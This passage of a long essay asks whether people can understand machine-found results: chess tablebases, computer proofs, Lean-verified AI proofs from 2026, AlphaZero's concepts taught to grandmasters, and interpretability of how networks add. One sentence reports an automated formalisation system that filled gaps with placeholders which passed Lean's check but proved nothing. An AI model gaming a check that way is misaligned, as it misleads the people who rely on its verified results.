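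A player can still check any single step of such a line by comparing the move that brings White one turn closer to mate with the alternatives, whose results are also in the table. But the player lacks a reason that covers many positions at once, such as "keep the enemy king near the edge".

### Looking for rules in the tables

John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, searched the tables for lessons that people could use. In three books from the 1990s, beginning with *Secrets of Rook Endings*, he studied endings with up to five pieces. He paid particular attention to positions in which having to move is a disadvantage for either side. A computer can list them all, and a player who learns the important ones can steer towards or away from them.

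The tables also corrected old beliefs. Since the nineteenth century, most players had thought a knight could hold out against two bishops. In the 1980s, Ken Thompson's tables showed that the bishops usually win, although it can take them 66 moves.

Ivan Bratko's group in Ljubljana automated part of the search for rules. Around 2010, Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Bratko studied the ending of bishop and knight against a lone king. Winning it takes up to 33 moves, and even experienced players sometimes fail. Their program learned rules from the table, then found positions where those rules worked badly. A chess expert explained in ordinary terms what mattered in each position, and the program had to find better rules that used the explanation.

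The result was a short hierarchy of goals, such as driving the king towards a corner that the bishop can attack. Chess teachers judged the instructions useful. A player who follows them will not always find the quickest mate, but will know the purpose of each move.

The expert's part was important. In the early 1980s, Ross Quinlan's program learned decision trees that correctly classified rook-against-knight positions, but chess players could make little sense of the trees.

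Those successes come from endings with four or five pieces. Nobody seems to have found similar goals for the 549-move win, and there may be none. The Syzygy tables use less than half a bit per position, so they must contain a lot of regularity. But as with the short descriptions of a network's features, a pattern that helps a computer save space may mean nothing to a player.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

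Chess players who have the table can choose moves without knowing why they work. Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a theorem is true as well as establish that it is, but in the 1970s computers began to produce proofs that did only the second.

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. They then used over a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements can occur in that map, so no map needs five colours.

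In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning that someone can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do this for the computer's part. Belief in the theorem therefore depended partly on the reliability of a program and a machine, much as belief in an experimental result depends on the instruments. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed what "proof" means.

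Some proofs by people are just as hard to take in as a whole. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a basic kind of algebraic structure, runs to tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood it. Each part had its experts, who understood the proof collectively, as an aircraft company's staff understand an airliner. When the start-up Axiom Math translated the classification into computer-checkable code in 2026, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

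Later work also answered much of Tymoczko's worry about reliability. In 1997 four mathematicians reduced the number of arrangements in the four-colour proof to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a proof-checking program had verified the whole argument. Even so, nobody has found a proof short enough to follow by hand.

A larger example concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². The question is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825.

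They gave each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two conditions: at least one of its variables is true, and at least one is false. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, far too many to try one by one. The program split the problem into about a million cases and used the conditions to rule out huge groups of colourings at once. The run took two days on 800 processors and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes.

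Showing that 7,824 is possible takes a much smaller proof than showing that 7,825 is impossible. The first needs only a single colouring, which a laptop can check in moments, while the second has to exclude every colouring. A separate program confirmed that the proof does this, but the proof doesn't explain why 7,825 is the first number with no valid colouring.

### What a formal check guarantees

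Many mathematicians now check proofs with Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and the steps between them. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether the steps follow from basic axioms without gaps. Versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. This precaution is sensible, since Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked.

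In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared it correct.

The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what the community confirmed: the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles without errors, the theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Programs can do most of this checking, but experts have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly.

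A successful check guarantees nothing about any explanation published alongside the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a small example. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a written argument that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The argument factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and p(0) is 1. The model produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true and the code was sound, but the written argument was still wrong.

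In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and its Lean code. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and gets its bound from a different sum. The researchers say the Lean code does not verify the paper's proof, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

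Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers of the paper may therefore be trying to understand an argument that no computer has checked. As a partial remedy, *Unit* (2026), a paper on a new proof checker, suggests writing both versions so that people can compare them lemma by lemma.

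### Reading 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

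*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results have Lean proofs, although Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired fourteen. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one proof.

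Mathematicians who have looked at the manuscripts disagree about their quality. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable but worries about those without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI rubbish. Melissa Lee of Monash University reports that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems.

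People have managed to understand some AI proofs. Bañuelos (2026) describes one case in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*. GPT-6 Astra found a first proof of a conjecture in late September, and Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting it. OpenAI then released its own proof of the same conjecture, and Kogler posted his paper four hours later. He considers his version much better.

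If each of the 372 families took two people ten days, one pair would need about ten years for the whole release, while a hundred pairs could finish in under six weeks. This limit is practical but hard to overcome, since few people may know enough about any particular problem. The model also averages three hours per result, so new proofs could arrive much faster than people can understand them.

Mathematicians can use a result before anyone understands its proof. The October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who found that the result let him avoid several technical complications. He said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

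The Riemann proof is much larger, but people have made faster progress in shortening it. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the shorter version passed all his checks. Sernau's group also published an edition meant for readers, which is about four times as long, at 300,000 lines.

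Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is also writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without fully proving any of them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge himself acknowledging that he was publishing a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

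### Automation without understanding

In *Automation Without Understanding*, a July essay, Park (2026) argues that a proof is a product, while understanding is a capacity that people acquire through years of training and pass on to others. Machines may produce more and more proofs, but somebody still has to interpret, test and extend them. If governments conclude that machines can do the mathematics and stop training mathematicians, people will lose the ability to read the books they still have. The essay mainly argues for American research funding, but it also bears on whether people could understand a more capable machine.

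The main example is a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day, explaining that human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the model's argument before other mathematicians could build on it.

Park adds that formal checking also depends on human knowledge. One team's automated attempt to formalize the Erdős disproof in Lean failed because the library lacked the necessary number theory. The system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team succeeded only by assuming the two deepest results.

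Missing libraries are less of an obstacle than they were in July. By early September Anthropic's agents had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November the company said the job now took 30 hours. Alpöge's code relies on no library except Mathlib. The argument's distinction between a proof and an understanding of it has held up better. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, compiled Anthropic's code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

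One reply to Park is that mathematicians have often simplified opaque proofs. The first proofs of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, appeared in 1896 and were long and difficult. In 1980 Donald Newman published a proof only a few pages long. Mathematicians could use the Erdős disproof almost at once, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits it with inspiring further work.

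This reply looks stronger than it is because textbooks mostly contain proofs that somebody managed to simplify. After half a century, nobody has found a proof of the four-colour theorem that people can follow by hand. Simplifying a proof also takes people trained to recognise a good explanation, so the reply supports Park's case for keeping mathematicians. It counts only against the stronger claim that a proof nobody understands today will never be understood.

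People can also check and simplify a proof before they fully understand it. The mathematician Peter Scholze told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he doubted he could rebuild one of his own proofs in his head. A team led by Johan Commelin then entered it into Lean, a program that checks proofs. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team used the program as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. The software kept track of details that no one could hold in mind, so the team could work on one part at a time.

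### What a language model remembers

Language models have two kinds of memory that help with work on this scale. The first is the knowledge in their weights, which covers more fields than any one person could study. The Erdős disproof used deep results from algebraic number theory to settle a question about points in a plane. A geometer might not have known those results, or might not have thought to try them. Once the model made the connection, though, specialists from both fields could explain it to each other.

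The other kind of memory is the context, the text that a model can process at one time. Several current models accept about a million tokens. If a line of Lean takes ten tokens, the 76,000-line Riemann proof would just fit, but the original proof would need about 170 contexts. So even the model that wrote the original could not have read it all at once and had to save intermediate results in files and return to them, as people do with paper. Bostrom's idea that a digital mind might grasp relationships at a glance could therefore apply at most to the shorter proof.

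With both the chess tables and the giant proofs, people can reliably predict the outcome, explore what happens when they change a position or an assumption, and describe the mechanism step by step. They have also found reasons for the results in small endings and in some of the proofs. For the rest, the evidence so far suggests a practical limit, which tools and division of labour are already pushing back. The 549-move win may be an exception if no explanation of it is much shorter than the table, but then machines would have no shorter explanation either.

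## What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, constantly meets positions it has never seen and still beats the best human players, so it must have learned something that carries over from one position to another. A tablebase, by contrast, stores an answer for every position it covers, so it may contain no general idea to learn. AlphaZero also learned without seeing any human games. If people can still pick up its ideas, then a program that learns differently from humans can still form concepts that humans can understand.

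### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero has two parts, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. A neural network takes in a position and computes a probability for each possible move, along with a number for the likely result of the game. A search program then explores possible continuations, uses the network to judge the positions it reaches, and spends more time on the promising ones. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, and training takes advantage of this:

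1. A network with random weights plays against itself, with the search choosing the moves.
2. The program stores the positions from these games, the move probabilities that the search settled on, and the final results.
3. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's first guess closer to the search's choice, and its predicted result closer to the real one.
4. The improved network plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

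McGrath's group trained AlphaZero for a million steps, with 4,096 positions in each, and switched to an updated network for playing the training games every 1,000 steps. The programmers supplied the rules of chess but no openings, advice or piece values.

### Familiar concepts in the network

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had nevertheless arrived at concepts that chess players use. They began with concepts that a short program can compute, many of them from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. For instance, a program can return 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. For each concept and each layer, they looked for weights that made this formula as accurate as possible:

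w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b ≈ c

The z's are the network's activations for a position, and c is the value of the concept. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. Researchers call such a formula a linear probe. The group fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

A probe might succeed only because the concept is easy to work out from the board. The group therefore fitted the same probes to the raw description of the board and to an untrained network, and for many concepts the probes did badly on both. As the network trained, probe accuracy often rose sharply after about 32,000 steps. The group also checked how much the network's predicted result depended on each type of piece, and after 128,000 steps the pieces' relative values were close to the ones beginners learn from books.

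These probes show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. They can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into patterns without human labels, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations also predicted Stockfish's measure of threats less accurately.

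### Extracting ideas without naming them first

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that grandmasters' games lacked. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions they needed to describe the activations. In layer 19, the last in the network's main body, they needed 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games, about 5% more than the 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The raw descriptions of the boards showed no such gap (728 against 730). This makes it plausible that AlphaZero's games contain something extra,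 but the count doesn't show whether the difference comes from ideas or quirks.

To find candidate ideas, the researchers used the search. For any position, it produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If there is an idea behind the preferred line, the activations along it should have something in common that the activations along the rejected lines lack. The researchers therefore looked for a vector v, with one entry for each activation, such that

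v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Among the vectors that satisfy this, the method picks the one with the smallest total |v₁| + |v₂| + …, so most entries are zero. (A vector of zeros would pass the test as written, so a working version also needs something like a minimum gap between the two sides.)

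Suppose there are only three activations, with values (2, 1, 5) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) on the rejected one. The vector (0, 0, 1) gives these lines scores of 5 and 1, so it passes. Many other vectors also pass, but each additional move or rejected line eliminates some of them.

When the idea is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers dropped pairs of lines that the search had rated about equal, since the choice between them could have been arbitrary. They also wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, so they used positions in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger player should score about 61% of the points.

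### Filtering for teachable and new ideas

Many of the resulting vectors were no use for teaching, because they represented well-known ideas or fitted only a single position. The researchers first filtered them by checking whether another network could learn each idea from examples. For each vector, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line passed the same test. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

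The students that studied examples of one idea did much better. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from directions typical of grandmasters' games, then from the same number of directions typical of AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. A vector that passes is therefore unusual in grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may still be able to understand it.

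The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, 17 or 18 out of a thousand candidates would have passed both.

### Testing four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues name them in the preprint but don't say who got which score. All four have held a world championship title of some kind.

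Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas and wrote down their thoughts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each player had a different set of ideas. Nobody named or described the ideas to them, so they had only the moves to learn from.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
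|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The journal version gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which does not match the scores printed beside it.)

One of the puzzles shows what grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster puts a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. White seems to have taken an extra move to get it there.

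Black castles, and after some captures in the centre the white queen stands on d4. Black moves a knight to g4, which leaves the queen open to capture by a bishop. Most players would save the queen, but in AlphaZero's line White takes the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop take the queen, and recaptures the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and continues developing its pieces.

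The sacrifice works because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king more exposed, which makes White better. If the pawn had stayed on its starting square, White would be losing. The point of the odd bishop move was to lure the pawn forward, and anyone who plays chess can understand this once somebody points it out.

### How much the scores prove

The players improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If the lessons had made no difference, and each of the ten ideas that changed was equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would go up about 5.5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would be much stronger evidence. But a net gain of eleven puzzles from eight gains, three ties and two losses implies a standard error of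 at least 0.32.

The first player also accounts for nearly half of the total gain, and because that player started at zero, their score could not have fallen. The other three went from 13 out of 40 to 19 out of 39, or from about 33% to 49%. With so few puzzles, an easier set in the last round could explain a good part of that improvement, even though the researchers assigned puzzles to the rounds at random.

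The grandmaster study had no control group either. A good control would have been players of similar strength who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for the network students but not for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters might simply have learned to look for strange moves, but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. However, the network students that had studied one idea also improved on random positions, so even they learned something more general than that idea.

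The experiment also cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire, because the teachability filter passed only ideas that an earlier version of the program could learn from examples. Not all of the 97.6% that failed were unteachable, since many were too familiar or too narrow. But the filter would have removed any idea that no one could learn from examples before any person saw it.

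A player can also find the right move for the wrong reason. Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that they counted a correct move as wrong if the player's comments showed mistaken reasoning. The scores are therefore better evidence of understanding than a count of correct moves, although a comment about one position does not show that the player grasped what that position has in common with the others.

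Even the researchers found that hard to say. In another puzzle for the same idea as the bishop move, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's king. One grandmaster explained the queen move well, noting which black knight move it stopped and which pawn it protected, and called the pawn advance "not natural". But it is not obvious what this plan has in common with a queen sacrifice that depends on a pawn on h6. Schut and colleagues suggest that both exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but that could describe a lot of good chess. The player who studied this idea still improved from zero to two out of four. People often learn to recognise things they cannot define, such as a composer's style, and the player may have done the same here.

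The researchers suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies basic ideas, rather than in the ideas themselves. Grandmasters already know about sacrifices, weak pawns and exposed kings, but they have strong habits about which matter in which positions. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If the researchers are right, the grandmasters were learning new combinations of concepts they already had. This should be much easier than forming a wholly new concept, which cognitive closure would rule out.

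### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

AlphaZero is only one learner. If very different networks all learned the same concepts, those concepts would probably reflect the world more than the quirks of any one network. People live in the same world, so they might be able to learn those concepts too.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Pierucci and colleagues describe it, the hypothesis is that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even if their training objectives differ and one learns from pictures while another learns from text. The name refers to Plato, who thought there was a single reality behind the changing appearances of things.

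Two networks arrange their activations differently, so comparing them number by number is pointless. Researchers instead give both networks matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and check whether items that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

Comparisons between networks can produce good matches by accident. With ten pictures and ten independent activations for each, a linear formula can exactly reproduce any ten numbers, even numbers from a network that has learned nothing related. Bigger networks have more activations, which allows more accidental matches. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the similarity measures for model size. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the evidence for overall convergence then became much weaker, but the networks still had similar sets of items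 as close neighbours. Two maps of a city could likewise show the same streets next to each other but give the city different overall shapes. Gröger's group calls this more modest similarity between networks the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that such correlations cannot establish what a representation is about, because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose the same pattern of activity occurs when a network sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night. The pattern might represent horses and occasionally occur by mistake, or it might represent anything that is either a horse or a cow in the dark. Finding exactly the same pattern in a second network would not show which interpretation is correct.

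Even perfect agreement among machines would not show that people can share their concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could independently arrive at the same distinction while people still had no adequate description of it. The image classifiers that rely on patterns invisible to people are a milder example, since an altered picture that fools one of them often fools others too. (We do have the concept of a pattern too faint to see, so these patterns are not xeno-representations.)

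The classifiers agree about something that people cannot see, and disagreement among machines is just as poor a guide to what people can understand. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random starting weights and compared the four networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening. Two of the networks gave a knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a pawn move nearly as much. Human experts know both replies well and consider them about equally good, so the networks disagreed about something that people understood. It is more informative to compare machines with people directly, as McGrath's group did with its probes, or to try to teach people what a machine has learned.

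People have grasped the reasons behind some of AlphaZero's surprising moves, and four grandmasters became better at predicting others, probably in part because they had learned its ideas. Researchers can also locate an idea as a direction in the network's activations and train another network on examples of it, but they have described only a small part of the mechanism that produces the moves. The players seem to have missed some ideas for practical reasons, since they had few examples and limited time and could not ask the program questions. The experiment kept only teachable ideas, so it could not have revealed a limit in principle on what humans can understand.

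## How neural networks add numbers

Addition is a simpler test than chess. People already understand the task, so if they find a network's way of adding hard to follow, the difficulty must lie in the method. Researchers have reconstructed almost all of the method used by one tiny network, and part of the method used by a commercial language model.

### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. This means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping only the remainder. A clock does the same with 12, so eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

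The network had a single layer and roughly 227,000 weights. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly became almost perfect on pairs outside its training set. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

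Nanda's group found that the finished network turned numbers into angles and added by rotation. On a clock of 12 hours, the method works like this:

1. Each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240 degrees.
2. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn and 90 degrees.
3. An angle of 90 degrees belongs to 3, so the answer is 3.

A network has no protractor, so it stores each angle θ as a cosine and a sine. It can then combine two angles with formulas from school trigonometry:

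cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

For 7 and 8, the first line gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

On the clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

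With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles at once. On these circles, each number is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places round from the one before it, instead of one place. An answer that is 8 too high lands beside the correct one on the 14-place circle, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn. On the 35-place circle it lands almost opposite. If all five circles counted equally, this wrong answer would score 1.4 in total and the right one 5.

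### Checking the explanation

A formula that fits a network's answers may not describe how the network reaches them, since every correct method of addition gives the same sums. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested their formulas inside the network, replacing the activations of 433 of its 512 neurons with values calculated from sines and cosines. The network's accuracy did not change, and a finer measure of its error rose by only 3%.

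They also removed parts of the final scores. Removing any of the five circles made the error much larger, but keeping only the five circles reduced the error by 70%. The explanation therefore worked slightly better than the full network, apparently because the rest of the computation was noise. When they cut off the ten signals that carry the cosines and sines to the output, the network did worse than random guessing.

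The explanation also accounts for the sudden jump. The rotation method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was largely in place by 9,400, while the network still failed on unfamiliar pairs. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers. Testing only the network's answers would have missed an ability that had been developing for thousands of passes.

Nanda and colleagues say this work took "significant amounts of manual effort", though the network did only one task. They point out that larger models use more and larger circuits to do much harder tasks.

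### Clock or pizza

Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) reported that similar networks may add in a different way. The researchers changed attention, the step that moves information from one token to another, so that it always weighted the two numbers equally. Without adjustable attention, a network can't easily multiply cosines and sines as the trigonometric formulas require. These networks seemed to average the two points instead.

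On a clock face, the point halfway between 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees. Doubling that gives 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, so the answer is 3. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and the point halfway between them lies at 45 degrees, exactly opposite the first midpoint. All pairs with the same total on the clock have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines for different totals divide the disc into slices, which is why the method is named after a pizza.

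The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the disc, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals differ. A real network can avoid this by using several circles, since numbers that face each other on one circle are usually closer on another. Zhong's group cut a network that added modulo 59 down to a single circle, and it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4%. When they isolated individual circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%.

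McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) question whether the two methods are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they compare both with the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on that circle, and only the right answer belongs to every group. On this description, clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. McCracken's group also showed why a few circles are enough, since the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

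In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined networks that Zhong's group had published and found the same flat disc of midpoints in the network labelled a clock as in the one labelled a pizza. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong's group described it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

Researchers were still arguing over a step in this tiny network almost three years after Nanda's group had claimed to "fully reverse engineer" it. They all accept that the network puts numbers on circles and combines several circles to find the answer, but they disagree about whether it multiplies or averages in between. Experiments that delete a circle cannot settle this, because the deletion should hurt the network's performance under both accounts. An explanation can therefore be good enough for controlling a network and still be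 wrong about how one of its steps works.

Multiplication shows how a method can look incomprehensible because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found a jumble of all possible frequencies instead of a few clean circles. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the jumble comes from arranging the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

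| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Mathematicians have known for centuries how to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves 5 when divided by 7. A network that multiplies modulo 113 uses the same method. Its representations of the numbers look jumbled until the numbers are ordered by exponent. They then form a few circles, and the network multiplies by adding positions around them. If researchers had stopped at the wrong ordering, they might have mistaken these for xeno-representations, which match no human concept.

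### Sums inside a language model

Language models learn to add while predicting text, without being trained specifically to do it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with six to eight billion weights each. They found that the models store a number as a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for its size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36 degrees. For 36 + 59, the last digits, 6 and 9, are at 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5, the last digit of 95.

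To test this, they overwrote a model's activations for a number with values calculated from the helix. For addition, the calculated values had 86% of the effect of the real activations. For multiplying by 1.5, they had 66%, which was less than a general statistical summary of the activations achieved. The helix therefore probably leaves something out. Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than one procedure.

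Both groups went looking for the machinery of arithmetic. A method for arbitrary prompts would have to find the relevant parts without anyone guessing beforehand what they were. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs for this purpose. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active on one prompt, with arrows showing how much each contributed to later features and to the output. Researchers build one in several steps:

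1. They train a substitute for the model's neurons that is made of features. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce what the neurons compute.
2. They run a prompt and record the active features. Wherever the substitute falls short of the real model, they add an error term that makes up the difference. They also hold attention fixed as it was on that prompt.
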